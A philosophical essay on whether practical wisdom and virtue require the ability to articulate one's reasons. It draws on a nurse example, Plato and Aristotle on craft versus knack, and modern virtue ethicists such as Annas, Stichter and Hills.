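# Does practical wisdom require the ability to state one's reasons?

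## What does it mean to say that a wise person must be able to give reasons?

Practical wisdom is the settled ability to judge well what to do, all things considered. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about whether someone with this ability must also be able to explain her choices. Many of them model virtue on practical skill, such as a builder's or a musician's, so what we know about skilled work also bears on the question.

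Suppose a nurse with twenty years' experience is looking after a dying man. His family ask her whether he will recover, and she tells them that he will not. Then they ask what his last days will be like. She says she will sit down with them in the morning to talk about that, and she does. Assume she was right both to answer the first question at once and to postpone the second. Some days later, in a quiet hour, a colleague asks her why she waited. "It was not the moment," she says, and when the colleague presses her, she has nothing to add.

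The case stipulates that the nurse judged well, so philosophers can disagree only about her short answer. Some think a wise nurse could have said more. Others think she is no less wise, even if her answer left something out.

### Wisdom, virtue, skill and knack

"Practical wisdom" translates Aristotle's word *phronesis*. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026), Aristotle describes the person who has it as good at deliberating about the good life in general, rather than about some part of it such as health or strength. He says Thales and Anaxagoras knew remarkable things but lacked practical wisdom. The virtue ethicist Rosalind Hursthouse, cited in the same entry, adds that practically wise people are perceptive and can see when someone who is smiling is hurt or frightened. The nurse probably noticed something of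 this sort at the bedside.

A virtue is a settled trait, such as kindness or courage, that leads someone to act well and for the right reasons. John McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, describes kindness as a reliable sensitivity to something that situations require of people, and contrasts it with the blind instinct of a lioness defending her cubs. He also argues that no virtue can operate on its own. A person sensitive only to other people's feelings would sometimes spare someone's feelings when another person's rights should have decided the matter, so real kindness includes being able to tell when feelings should give way. The nurse has to make a similar judgment about candour and gentleness. Because all the virtues require this kind of judgment, arguments about whether virtue requires explaining oneself are largely the same as arguments about whether practical wisdom does.

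Both words apply to ordinary people, not only to saints. Julia Annas's *Virtuous People and Moral Reasons* (2022) describes the virtuous person as an ordinary person with a job and a family, considered as having whatever virtues she has, to the extent that she has them. So the requirements of virtue apply to people like the nurse.

A skill is a learned ability to do something well under changing conditions. A knack is an ability that someone has picked up by practice or imitation without understanding why it works. Stichter's *Ethical Expertise* (2007) traces the contrast to Plato, whose Socrates classed cooking and rhetoric as knacks. If only people who can state the principles of what they do have a skill, then the nurse has a knack at best, and the matter is settled by definition, without argument. Stichter's later handbook chapter, *Virtue as a Skill*, points to another way of drawing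 the line, which comes from Gilbert Ryle. Tying a shoelace goes much the same way every time, whereas a skill is exercised in endlessly different ways. By that test the nurse has a skill, since no two families need quite the same thing from her. Defining a knack as an ability without understanding leaves open whether understanding requires words.

Philosophers compare virtue with skill partly because people acquire both by doing. Aristotle says that we become builders by building and just by doing what is just. Both also have to cope with situations nobody has listed in advance. A trainee on the nurse's ward might begin with the rule that families get an immediate answer to every question, and then meet a family for whom the rule is wrong. Annas likens such rules to training wheels, which the learner needs at first and drops as she comes to grasp what generosity or courage is for. Those who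 make the comparison also hope that moral knowledge will look less mysterious if it turns out to be a kind of ordinary know-how, since skills are more familiar than virtue.

Stichter distinguishes stronger and weaker versions of the comparison between virtue and skill. Linda Zagzebski thinks that virtues merely have skills associated with them. Aristotle, on Stichter's reading, thinks that virtues and skills are alike in structure. Annas goes further and counts virtues as skills whose possessor can explain her reasons, though she allows that many other skills are not like that. The term "skill model of virtue" covers both Aristotle's view and Annas's. Accepting the model therefore doesn't settle the nurse's case, because skilled people differ so much in how well they can explain what they do.

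### How much would the nurse have to say?

Articulacy is the ability to put one's reasons for a choice into words. The articulacy requirement is the claim that virtue and practical wisdom each require articulacy about one's own choices. In *Stupid Goodness*, an essay on people who respond well to reasons they cannot describe, Cullity distinguishes having a competence from having the opportunity to use it. A competent speaker cannot speak with a gag in her mouth, and neither can a person whose aphasia stops her from saying aloud the sentences she forms in her head. The requirement is most plausible as a demand for the competence. A nurse who was merely too tired to explain herself at the end of a shift would not fail it, which is why the colleague in the story asks in a quiet hour.

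It is less clear how much she must be able to say. A chess master who reports only that she saw it was the right move has presumably not explained enough, but Stichter asks whether she would also have to go through the other possible moves and rule each of them out, and finds no settled answer among philosophers. Four grades of articulacy are worth telling apart:

1. Pointing to the feature that mattered. "They hadn't taken in the first answer yet." The nurse need not add why that was a reason to wait.
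2. Saying why it matters. People who have just heard that their father will die cannot do much with an account of how. They would keep the fright and lose the rest, and nothing had to be decided that night.
3. Linking it to other cases or to a general principle. She would wait with any family in that state. She would not wait if the doctors needed a decision by evening, or if the man seemed unlikely to live until morning. People are owed the truth, she might say, at a pace at which they can take it in.
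4. Defending it against objections. The son says that she had no business deciding what he could bear to hear. The colleague suspects her of sparing herself a hard conversation. She would have to reply, perhaps by saying that she told the family when the answer would come, that they were free to insist, and that she went back.

"It was not the moment" falls just short of even the lowest grade. The colleague learns that the timing was wrong, but not why. Similarly, McDowell's kind person may think of what he does only as "the thing to do", while a more articulate observer may classify it as kind. But none of the four grades requires anyone to name a virtue. Somebody without the word "kindness" could still say that the family had not taken in the news, so McDowell's remark alone rules out less than it might seem to. Robert Adams (2015), in *Comments on Intelligent Virtue*, a reply to Annas's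 2011 book, remembers a childhood home in which parents and children were always giving and questioning reasons about right and wrong but hardly ever discussed the traditional virtues.

Philosophers who require articulacy usually set a demanding standard. In passages from the 1990s that Stichter quotes, Annas asks that the skilled person justify particular decisions by a general grasp of principles, which is the linking grade. Elsewhere she speaks of an ability to "explain and defend" what one does, which sounds like the defending grade. A requirement of pointing alone would be far easier to support. An objection that defeats the demand for a defence may not affect the demand for pointing, and some of the disagreement would probably shrink if each side said which grade it meant.

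A high score on this scale does not guarantee good judgment either. Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, imagines a journalist about to leave for a conflict zone who must decide whether to tell her family where she is going. She rightly counts the lie as a reason against keeping quiet and their sleepless nights as a reason against telling them, but then decides to lie, which in this case is the wrong choice. A photojournalist on the same team understands why it is usually wrong to cause people anxiety, yet gives his own family's anxiety no weight when he decides what to tell them. Dishaw is writing about moral understanding, which means grasping why something is right or wrong and not only knowing that it is, and a footnote makes clear that the theory under examination does not require a person to be able to put her understanding into words. The two cases are still relevant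 here, because the journalist could state everything that mattered and choose badly, and the photojournalist could state the principle without seeing how it applied to his own decision. Seeing how a consideration bears on what to do is therefore different from explaining why an act is right, and the nurse, as the story is told, has done at least the first.

### Having reasons and thinking of them

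Defenders of the articulacy requirement say it does not demand that wise people run through their reasons before they act. Woodcock (2021), in *Thinking the Right Way (at the Right Time) about Virtues and Skills*, gives the example of Susan, an honest person who tells Helen the truth. On the view Woodcock describes, Susan only needs to understand why honesty is called for well enough to explain her decision if someone asks, and need not think about it as she speaks.

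Almost nobody requires a wise person to deliberate consciously before every act. Finnigan (2015), in *Phronēsis in Aristotle*, calls it a standard thesis of contemporary Aristotelian virtue ethics that people can act virtuously at once, without conscious deliberation. Some, including Christine Swanton in a passage Finnigan quotes, make an exception for novel or hard cases. Annas, the best-known defender of the requirement that a wise person be able to give reasons, agrees that virtuous action can be spontaneous. In *The phenomenology of virtue*, she rejects the suggestion that a good person's thoughts must be about virtue or about being good. Her later paper describes a bus passenger who stands up for a bullied child. Seeing that the treatment is unjust and that the child cannot rescue himself is enough to make the passenger act; she does not have to stop, reflect and make herself do it.

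The "almost" is needed because of some passages in Aristotle, collected by Finnigan, in which virtuous action comes from choice, choice comes from deliberation, and things done on the spur of the moment are voluntary but not chosen. Read strictly, these passages imply that the nurse's unhesitating reply to the family was less than fully virtuous. But Aristotle also says that courage shows itself better in sudden emergencies, when there is no time to deliberate. Finnigan treats the conflict as a puzzle about how Aristotle's claims fit together, and few people now would hold the strict view themselves.

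So the fact that the nurse acted without thinking does not count against the requirement. Her trouble comes later, when the colleague asks for her reasons and she has had plenty of time to think. Even in its relaxed form, the requirement excludes the kind of person Woodcock describes, who understands in general why she should be virtuous and acts flawlessly, but for some reason cannot say what made each decision right. The nurse may well be such a person.

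### Part, means, evidence, debt

"A wise person should be able to give reasons" can mean at least four things. The strongest reading is the articulacy requirement itself, that the ability to state one's reasons is part of wisdom. On this reading, the nurse is not wise, or not fully wise, however well she chose.

A different claim is that articulacy is a means of becoming wise. In a passage from *Intelligent Virtue* quoted by the blogger MacIver (2021), Annas says that learners acquire virtue through "the giving and receiving of reasons", in contrast with picking up a knack. Cullity claims more modestly that having a word for sentimentality as well as one for kindness can help a learner see the difference. An attentive person might still learn to see it from novels, or from life, without the words. Even if Annas is right about how people become wise, it doesn't follow that articulacy is part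 of being wise. The nurse might have learned a great deal in her first years by explaining every decision to a senior colleague, and since then lost the ability to explain her decisions but kept her good judgment.

The ability to give reasons can also be evidence of wisdom. The story stipulates that the nurse was right, but the family can judge her only by what she did and what she said about it. Stichter observes that a chess master who cannot explain her moves keeps her reputation as long as she keeps winning, whereas morality has no such simple test of success and people disagree about who the moral experts are. Cullity applies the same idea to a person's confidence in her own judgment, which is better justified if she can say what makes the judgment correct.

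Finally, people may owe one another reasons. Cullity imagines having to block a neighbour's driveway in an emergency. He gives as much notice as he can, apologises and offers to compensate, but never thinks to say why he is doing it. Cullity argues that there is still something wrong with how he has treated the neighbour, because respecting people includes accepting that they may ask why we treat them as we do. However, someone who tries hard to find the words and fails has not shown disrespect, and a story or analogy that conveys the point is as good as a description. If this is right, the nurse may owe the family more than a single sentence, even if she is perfectly wise.

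A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. Stichter denies that articulacy is part of moral expertise, but grants that people have good reason to ask supposed moral experts to justify themselves. An official might have a duty to publish her reasons even if writing them down neither improves her decisions nor proves anything about them. The claims that articulacy is part of wisdom and that it is evidence of wisdom are logically connected, because if wisdom includes articulacy, a complete inability to explain oneself counts against being wise. A fluent explanation could still prove very little, if foolish people explain themselves just as fluently. Support for one claim may also fail to support another. For example, if patients would not trust a nurse who never explained herself, that bears on whether explanations are evidence of wisdom, and perhaps on what she owes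 her patients, but it does not show that she judges badly.

The main dispute is over how much a virtuous person must be able to say about her reasons. Annas, who draws on ancient theories of craft in *Virtue as a skill* (1995), holds that virtue requires a grasp of principles and an ability to reflect on what justifies particular actions. McDowell and Stichter hold that someone can be reliably sensitive to what a situation requires, and so have virtue, even if she can say much less about why she acts as she does.

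## Did Plato and Aristotle require the wise to explain themselves?

Annas bases her requirement on the Socrates of Plato's early dialogues, and Stichter draws on Aristotle to answer her. In their best-known discussions of skill, Plato and Aristotle ask how someone with a real craft differs from someone who merely gets good results, not directly whether a wise person must be able to state her reasons. Their word for what the craftsman has is *logos*, which can mean an account, a reason or a principle, so the choice of translation sometimes matters.

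### The doctor and the cook

In the *Gorgias*, Socrates tells Polus, a young follower of the rhetoric teacher Gorgias, that rhetoric is only a knack for pleasing people, like cookery, and not a craft. Medicine and gymnastics look after the body, he says, and justice and legislation look after the soul. Each has a counterfeit: cookery for medicine, self-adornment for gymnastics, rhetoric for justice, and sophistry for legislation. People who practise the counterfeits pursue what is pleasant and ignore what is best. They also cannot give an account of the nature of what they offer, and so cannot state its cause.

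Later in the dialogue, Socrates says that a doctor has an account because he has investigated the patient's nature and the cause of the treatment (*Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 3*, trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1925). The cook has never looked into what pleasure is or where it comes from, and works by routine, remembering what usually happens. So if the cook can't say why a dish pleases, it is because he never found out. Socrates does not discuss a doctor who understands the illness but cannot put that understanding into words, so we can't tell from his remarks about cookery whether that doctor would have a craft.

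A person can speak fluently and still fail the test. Socrates imagines a doctor and a cook competing before an audience of boys over which of them knows good food from bad, and says the doctor would starve. His main example of a knack is rhetoric, which is practised by people who talk for a living. In the Ion, also on Perseus, Ion is a professional reciter of Homer who has just won first prize at a festival. He thinks nobody has ever had as many fine things to say about Homer, but he dozes off when people discuss any other poet. Socrates replies that poetry is a single field, like painting, and that nobody who can judge one painter's successes and failures is unable to judge any other painter's. If Ion spoke about Homer from craft, he could speak about Hesiod too. Socrates concludes that Ion is inspired, and that the inspiration reaches him from the Muse the way a magnet's pull passes along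 a chain of iron rings.

Ion can presumably point to what is good in a passage of Homer and say something about why, but he fails at the third grade of articulacy, which is linking one case to others. That is a severe standard for expertise. Stichter cites the philosopher Daniel Jacobson, who doubts it and asks whether a heart surgeon stops being an expert because she isn't qualified to perform many other operations.

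In Plato's *Apology* (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1914), Socrates tells the court how he searched Athens for someone wiser than himself. The poets could not tell him what their own poems meant, and almost any bystander could have explained them better. He says that the poets composed by nature and inspiration, without wisdom, but he doesn't call the poems bad. He therefore accepts that people can do fine work without being able to explain it, and denies only that knowledge produced the work. He would probably have admired what the nurse did for the family, but been convinced that she had not done it by wisdom.

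The craftsmen did better. They knew many fine things that Socrates did not, but they wrongly thought themselves wise about more important matters as well. Socrates doesn't say that he asked them to give an account of their work, though a reader who knows the *Gorgias* may assume that they earned his praise by giving one.

### Talent, practice and rules of thumb

Medicine is Socrates' best example of a craft whose practitioners can give an account of what they do, but it was a controversial example. Stichter relies here on a 1988 article by D.S. Hutchinson, who argues that Plato was taking sides in a fourth-century debate about practical knowledge. Plato favoured the view that a doctor must understand the universe as a whole before prescribing for one body. *On Ancient Medicine*, a treatise that survives among the works attributed to Hippocrates, holds that doctors had made their progress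 by trial and error, without deep theories, and would in time perfect medicine the same way.

Isocrates, who taught rhetoric in Athens, held a similar view of practical skills in general. He thought people acquire them through natural talent, training by experience and some instruction. Socrates dismissed the instruction as rules of thumb. Hutchinson calls Plato's side intellectualist and Isocrates' side empiricist, and thinks Plato was partly defending his own kind of education against rival teachers. He also finds that Plato later thought less of medicine, because he came to prefer mathematical precision and began to see medicine as an imprecise skill learned from experience. This is awkward for Annas, because according to Stichter, medicine is the only skill she names as meeting all of Socrates' conditions.

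The debate is less about being articulate than it first seems. A doctor who learned by trial and error could tell a pupil that barley gruel had helped the last ten patients with a similar fever, but she could not give a theory of why it helped. The empiricists gave up deep theory, but Isocrates taught public speaking and can hardly have thought that skilled people had nothing to say.

### What Aristotle says about experience

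In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates says the cook has *empeiria*, which Lamb translates as "habitude" and Benjamin Jowett as "experience". Aristotle uses the same word, also usually translated as "experience", with far more respect.

Aristotle contrasts experience with craft in the first chapter of the *Metaphysics*. Jagannathan (2017) translates and discusses the passage at length in *The Labors of Wisdom*, a dissertation on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom. Someone with experience knows that a treatment helped Callias when he had a particular fever, and that it helped Socrates and various others, while someone with the craft knows that it helps everyone of a certain constitution, such as bilious people with a burning fever. In practice, experienced people do better than those who have the account (*logos* again) but no experience, because a doctor has to cure Callias and not mankind. Aristotle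 still considers the craftsman wiser, because the experienced know only that something is so and the craftsman knows why. He adds that being able to teach is a sign of knowledge, and that craftsmen can teach while the merely experienced cannot.

This is as close as Aristotle comes to Socrates' test. But the theorists whom experienced people outdo are beginners with book-learning, and he does not say that experience beats a craft that includes experience. He says outright that craftsmen are wiser for some reason other than being better at acting. The chapter is also leading up to theoretical wisdom, so applying it to practical wisdom takes a further argument.

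Aristotle seems to require less in other passages, all from the *Nicomachean Ethics*. In the second book he says that matters of action are no more stable than matters of health. The general account of them is imprecise, and the account of particular cases, which falls under no craft or rule, is even less precise. People must therefore look to what suits the occasion, as in medicine and navigation. Stichter takes this to show that for Aristotle neither virtue nor skill involves a unified grasp of principles. Jagannathan replies that Aristotle only denies that a rule can settle particular cases, and that there is still a general account, which holds for the most part. The wording favours Jagannathan, because Aristotle mentions the general account before he turns to particulars. On either reading he is talking about what can be laid down in advance. A navigator who could not have derived her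 course from a rule may therefore still be able to give her reasons once she has chosen it, such as that the wind was backing and the rocks were close.

In the sixth book Aristotle says that practical wisdom requires knowledge of particulars as well as universals. For example, a person who knows that light meats are healthy, but not which meats are light, will not make anybody healthy. Someone who knows about poultry will do better. How much this second person understands depends on the Greek text. In the manuscripts, which Jagannathan follows, she knows that poultry is light and therefore healthy, which is at least the start of a reason. The editor Ingram Bywater brackets the words for "light and", and without them she knows only that poultry is healthy and may not know why.

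The most quoted passage comes near the end of the same book. In W.D. Ross's translation of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says we should attend to the "undemonstrated sayings and opinions" of experienced people, older people and people of practical wisdom no less than to demonstrations, because experience has given them an eye to see with. Jagannathan translates the same phrase as what they say or judge "without explanation". For Aristotle a demonstration is a strict proof from first principles, so in Ross's version these people could still be giving ordinary reasons, such as that the family had not taken in the news, whereas in Jagannathan's they might give none. In both versions Aristotle is advising listeners about whom to trust, and he does not say that the practically wise would have nothing to add if asked. The passage does count against the view that an unexplained judgment is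 worthless as evidence.

In the last chapter of the *Ethics*, Aristotle discusses people who cannot pass on what they know. He says that practising politicians seem to work from ability and experience rather than thought. They don't write or speak about their subject, and unlike doctors they don't teach it. He also mentions people who seem to be their own best doctors but can't help anyone else. He concludes that anyone who wants to make other people better should go beyond experience and learn what holds in general. This is a reason for teachers and lawmakers to be articulate, but it doesn't show that someone who only has to manage her own conduct needs to be as articulate.

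### Does Aristotle think virtue is a skill?

In a 2003 essay that Stichter quotes, Annas writes that Aristotle "rejects the idea that virtue is a skill". She calls him a lone voice against Plato and the Stoics, for whom virtue was the skill of living. Stichter objects that she has considered only one ancient theory of skill. Aristotle repeatedly compares virtue with building, medicine and navigation, which would be odd if he thought the comparison failed. So in Stichter's view, Aristotle rejects Plato's account of skill, sides with Isocrates, and keeps the comparison. Aristotle's example of lyre-players, who learn by playing the lyre, fits this reading, since Socrates in the *Gorgias* counts playing the harp in contests among the pursuits that aim only at pleasure.

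Annas's own view may be less simple than that sentence suggests. Finnigan cites her work of the 1990s as the leading defence of the opposite claim, that Aristotle did think of practical wisdom as a kind of skill. The two reports may both be right, since Annas could hold that Aristotle pictures moral growth as a learner's progress towards expertise and still deny that he counts the result as a skill. Aristotle does usually contrast craft with practical wisdom. In the second book of the *Ethics* he says that a craft product only has to be good in itself, whereas an act is done justly only if the person knows what she is doing, chooses it for its own sake and acts from a stable character. Of these conditions, craft requires only knowledge, which he says matters little or not at all for having the virtues. So Annas is right that he does not simply identify virtue with craft, but the difference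 he gives has nothing to do with how well craftsmen can explain themselves.

Stichter's case is weakest on the *Metaphysics*. He quotes the lines about bilious patients to show that a skilled doctor needs only general truths learned from cases, but he stops before Aristotle says that craftsmen know the cause. So an Aristotelian doctor would pass much of Socrates' test. "Empiricist" fairly describes how Aristotle thinks people acquire a craft, but not everything he thinks they then know. Stichter also appeals to modern research on experts, but that can show which account of skill is true, not which one Aristotle held.

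Finnigan asks how virtuous people can act on the spur of the moment if practical wisdom necessarily involves deliberation. One answer is that the wise deliberate unconsciously. Finnigan finds no sign of this idea in Aristotle, and adds that an unconscious search through every possibility should be slow, while virtuous people often act at once. A better suggestion is that they deliberated earlier. For example, Finnigan, a vegetarian, skims a menu without registering the meat dishes because an earlier decision has already ruled them out.

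If all virtue worked like this, wise people would have thought about their reasons at some point and could presumably recover many of them, which would give the articulacy requirement some support. But Finnigan rejects this as a general account of virtue because it is too demanding. A person who hugs a grieving friend or smiles at a nervous speaker may never have reflected on doing so, and the act is still virtuous. Finnigan leaves the puzzle unsolved. The nurse may have decided to wait because of something she worked out years ago, or she may never have reflected on it, like the person who hugs a friend.

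### Knowing that and knowing why

Jagannathan describes two opposed readings of Aristotle. C.D.C. Reeve and T.H. Irwin think that a practically wise person grasps first principles of action and can use them to explain why one ought to act as she does. McDowell and Sarah Broadie think that she knows what is good in each concrete situation, and that generalisations would be of little use to her. Jagannathan takes a middle position, arguing that Aristotle recognises two kinds of practical knowledge, experience and practical wisdom. Experience is knowing what kinds of action suit what kinds of circumstances, such as that standing one's ground in battle is courageous. People acquire it through a good upbringing, and Jagannathan argues that it is enough for acting virtuously in most ordinary circumstances. Practical wisdom adds an understanding of why the virtues are worth having in a human life,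 and it guides people when their experience is not enough.

There is good evidence for the first half of this. Aristotle says early in the *Ethics* that a well-brought-up student can begin from the fact that something is so without also needing to know why. One objection is that he later says nobody can be fully good without practical wisdom. Jagannathan answers that Aristotle is speaking there of virtue in the most authoritative sense, which suggests that there is also ordinary virtue. Aristotle also defines virtue by a standard that the practically wise person's account would set, but this doesn't imply that every virtuous person has that account herself.

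On this reading, the nurse has at least ordinary virtue, provided she knew that a family in that state should be given time. Whether she also has practical wisdom depends on whether she understands why. The natural test would be how she treats a family quite unlike any she has met, rather than how she answers a colleague's questions, because this understanding is meant to help people decide what to do. Jagannathan's later book, *Aristotle's Practical Epistemology* (2024), accordingly presents practical wisdom as a distinctively practical form of understanding. If Jagannathan is right, Aristotle does not require the ability to state one's reasons for ordinary virtue. For practical wisdom he requires a grasp of the reason why, which leaves open whether everyone who has that grasp can put it into words.

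One can derive the articulacy requirement from Aristotle, then, only by adding that whoever understands why something is right can say why. Socrates assumes something like this. In the *Laches*, another early dialogue, he gets the general Laches to agree that people can say what they know. Laches then fails to say what courage is, and Socrates remarks that an onlooker would find courage in the two men's deeds but not in their words. He takes this as a reason to keep inquiring. He does not argue that a person who cannot explain her courage must lack it, so Annas needs her own argument for this.

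## Why do some philosophers hold that virtue requires the ability to explain one's choices?

Annas first based her argument for the requirement on what it takes to have a skill, and later on how people learn one. Other philosophers accept her conclusion but think it needs better support. One alternative argument starts from what a good person must understand, and another from what makes experts succeed.

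### Three marks of a skill

In Annas's work of the 1990s, as Stichter sets it out, a genuine skill has three marks. The first is that an expert can teach it, because she has learned something she can pass on, which someone with a mere knack has not. The philosopher Paul Bloomfield, who shares this Socratic picture, thinks cooking is a knack, and cites a newspaper profile of a respected chef as evidence. The chef describes a feeling in the middle of his body that pulls him along, and adds, "You just follow it." But he seems to be explaining why he has moved around so much, so his remark is weak evidence about how he cooks.

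The second mark is a grasp of the principles that unify the whole field, which Ion lacked. This grasp matters in practice because a mechanic who has only memorised a list of repairs is stuck when a fault isn't on the list, whereas one who knows how engines work can reason about it.

The third mark is that the expert can explain what she does. For this, Annas asks for the linking grade of articulacy and sometimes the defending grade. Stichter notes a weaker version, on which somebody must be able to state the principles, but not necessarily the expert. The principles that justify the nurse's decision might then be found only in a textbook. Annas rules this version out because she wants the expert to supply the reasons herself.

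In a 1993 passage that Stichter quotes, Annas contrasts her view with versions of virtue ethics that treat virtue as "non-generalizable sensitivity". Stichter thinks the likely target is McDowell. Annas thinks moral agents should reflect on their separate judgments and look for a unified basis for them, as many modern moral theories also require. Her account of skill therefore depends partly on an ideal of the reflective person, and a reader who doesn't share that ideal has less reason to accept the account.

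Annas concedes that many real skills lack this structure. She imagines someone who says he learned plumbing just by watching old Joe, and she grants that gardeners can have expertise they cannot put into words. She answers that virtue is unlike these skills. *Intelligent Virtue* (2011) similarly claims only that virtue has a structure that some skills have. An inarticulate gardener is therefore not a counterexample to her view, but the comparison with skill also cannot settle whether virtue requires articulacy. If some skills require it and others don't, somebody has to show which kind virtue resembles, since a critic could just as well compare the nurse with the gardener.

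### Getting beyond copying

In passages of *Intelligent Virtue* that MacIver quotes, Annas says that virtue resembles the skills that unite a "need to learn" with a "drive to aspire". The need to learn is a need for other people, since learners start by imitating someone who already knows how. The drive to aspire is the learner's desire to understand what she is doing, to be able to do it for herself, and to get better as she meets new challenges. Annas thinks that getting to work every morning, which is sometimes called a skill, involves only routine.

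One can set out her argument in steps:

1. People acquire virtue from others, and begin by copying them and following simple instructions.
2. Copying prepares a learner only for situations like the ones she has seen, and virtue has to cope with many others.
3. To go further, she must grasp which features of the example mattered, and why.
4. She grasps this by asking for reasons and hearing them.
5. So a person who has acquired virtue can give reasons for what she does.

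Suppose a trainee watches the nurse answer the family's first question and put off the second. She could copy the nurse by always answering one question and postponing the next, by never discussing a patient's last days in the evening, or by sitting down whenever she has bad news. She can't tell from watching which of these mattered. If the nurse says, "They hadn't taken in the first answer yet," the trainee knows what to look for. The following week, when a calm widow who has already nursed two dying parents asks what to expect, the trainee can act on the same reason by answering at once, even though the nurse had delayed.

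Annas gives similar examples. In one that Adams discusses, a young person who associates bravery with warriors sees a friend with cancer behaving bravely in hospital. The friend is not fighting anybody and cannot run away, so a learner who knew only what brave warriors do would be confused. Annas (2016) describes generosity in the same way in her lecture *Virtue and Heroism*. A learner starts by writing cheques, then comes to see that some occasions call for time and effort, and that a condescending gift is not generous.

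The third step of the argument is plausible, but the fourth is less secure. A supervisor who only winced when the trainee chose a bad moment would still be teaching her something, and after two hundred families the trainee might have learned to choose well. Patients would suffer because she learned more slowly, so this would be a bad way to run a ward, but she could still learn. Annas is right, though, to take teachers seriously. Small (2014), in *The Transmission of Skill*, complains that both main theories of know-how focus on the individual's practice and treat the expert's teaching as peripheral. But teaching includes demonstrating and correcting as well as giving reasons.

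Adams has a different worry, that a virtue such as honesty may not be a single thing to learn. He cites what he calls the largest study of moral education, on children in grades five to eight, which found very little correlation between honesty in one type of situation and honesty in others. One explanation he finds plausible is that lying, stealing and cheating in a test are wrong for different reasons, so a child needs to understand what is wrong with each. This explanation still gives the exchange of reasons a role, but it casts doubt on the unifying principles. It therefore supports the second grade of articulacy, saying why something matters, better than the third. Annas could answer that the children had not yet become honest because they lacked a unified grasp of honesty.

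### Does an expert have to keep the reasons she learned from?

The last step treats a means of becoming virtuous as part of being virtuous. A woman who learned French from a grammar book may still speak it correctly forty years later, even if she can no longer state any of the rules. If learners can discard their early rules, perhaps they can discard the reasons too.

Annas has two good replies. The first is that rules and reasons serve different purposes. A rule such as "don't give money to people who email you" picks out a kind of action, and a learner can safely drop it only because she now sees what generosity is for. If she lost that understanding too, she would have nothing to guide her. The second is that nobody ever finishes learning. In her 2022 paper, Annas says that having a virtue means aspiring to do better, and that we can't understand what virtues are without understanding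 how they develop. So even virtuous people presumably still need what learners need.

Both replies give a virtuous person a reason to keep her understanding, but they do less to show that she must be able to put it into words. Without that ability, the nurse can still improve. After an evening that goes badly, she may handle the next family better because she now notices something she used to miss. A ward where nobody could explain anything would probably train its new nurses poorly, but a few articulate nurses would be enough to prevent that. The emphasis on development may even work against the argument. Liu (2026), who builds on Annas, holds that a learner must change significantly through cultivating virtue before she can understand what virtue is. If so, a beginner who hears a good reason may be able to repeat it long before she understands it.

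Annas's own examples of good people are also less articulate than her theory requires. *Virtue and Heroism* discusses the inhabitants of Le Chambon, a small French town that sheltered Jews during the German occupation. She says that they acted bravely and generously, and criticises moral theories that admire heroes while dismissing what the heroes say about themselves. But the townspeople said only that they had done the right thing and that anyone could have done it. Another rescuer whom she quotes called it "common sense and common caring for people", which at least begins to explain what mattered. Perhaps they could all have said more if questioned patiently, but Annas praises them without finding out, so she seems to judge actual people mainly by what they did.

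Such a demanding requirement also excludes some people altogether. MacIver reads Annas as denying that people with Down's syndrome can be virtuous, and suggests a way to make this less harsh. Someone who always did the right thing out of a naturally pleasant character, without striving for it, might be fully ethical but not virtuous in Annas's sense. The nurse could then be as good a person as anyone. But this defense makes the requirement less important, since lacking virtue would no longer be a moral shortcoming.

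### What separates skill from habit?

Annas holds that virtuous people often act immediately, without deliberating, but that virtue is intelligent in a way that routine is not. Hasselberger (2017), in *Knowing More than We Can Tell*, treats the fact that people often act skilfully and virtuously without deliberating as a puzzle for skill models, and criticises Annas's response to it. A stronger published objection is that she fails to distinguish skill from mindless habit, since people acquire both through repetition and act on both without reasoning first. Annas adds that skilled people can give reasons. But if they do not think about those reasons when they act, it is unclear how having them makes the action any less mindless.

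Being able to explain an action does not make it intelligent. A driver who means to go to the airport might turn off at the exit for home out of habit. She can explain why that exit leads to her house, but the turn was still mindless.

Annas, like Ryle, would say that a skilled response fits the situation and a routine one does not. Adams finds her helpful here and takes her to mean that present thinking informs a trained ability even when the person does not think through each step again. A pianist who plays more slowly because the hall echoes is adjusting to her circumstances, which the driver is not doing, but she might adjust without being able to say anything about it. If adjusting makes an ability a skill, we can distinguish skill from routine without requiring the ability to explain. If being able to explain makes it a skill, the driver's wrong turn counts as skilled. Annas could require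 both and say that the pianist's reasons guide her adjustments. She would then have to explain how reasons guide someone who is not thinking about them, and why they could not guide someone who had no words for them.

Aristotle offers a different way to distinguish skill from habit. A skill can be used to produce opposite results, as when a doctor's knowledge equips her either to cure a patient or to poison him. Neither habits nor virtues are like this, since being honest doesn't make someone good at lying. If this power to produce opposites is what makes skill intelligent, then virtue must be intelligent in some other way, and Annas loses the comparison her argument relies on.

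### Understanding as a set of abilities

*The Intellectuals and the Virtues* (Hills 2015) describes intellectualism about virtue as the view that a virtuous person must always be able to have an explicit, conscious grasp of why her action is right. Alison Hills accepts this view, as Annas does, but she thinks Annas's argument does not establish it and offers a further defence.

Much of the support for this view comes from Hills's work on moral understanding. In a 2009 paper quoted in the abstract of a talk, *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*, she says that a virtuous person is an authority on what is right. Such a person is "her own moral compass", while other people merely have access to one. For example, a senior nurse might tell a trainee, "With families like that, wait until morning." The trainee believes her and waits. She does the right thing and knows that it is right, but she is relying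 on the senior nurse's judgment. In a 2020 paper, Hills calls this kind of teaching transmission and contrasts it with propagation, which gives the learner first-hand knowledge and understanding.

On Hills's account, the trainee lacks certain abilities, which Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, summarises as the abilities to give and follow moral explanations and to draw moral conclusions. Someone who understands why the nurse should wait can follow another person's explanation and put it in her own words. She can work out from the facts about the family that waiting is right, and she can find the reason if she is told that waiting is right. She can also do these things for a similar but not identical family.

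Together these claims support the articulacy requirement. A virtuous person must be her own authority on what is right, which requires moral understanding, and that includes the ability to explain. This argument has a clear advantage over Annas's because it doesn't depend on how anyone learned. If the nurse once had an explanation and has lost it, she has lost part of her understanding. The argument also requires less articulacy. Hills needs the second grade, saying why something matters, and the part of the third that involves applying a reason to similar cases. She doesn't need the fourth, answering objections, since people can understand why something is right and still be poor at that. The word "always" is strict, though, because it rules out any virtuous act whose reasons the person doesn't grasp.

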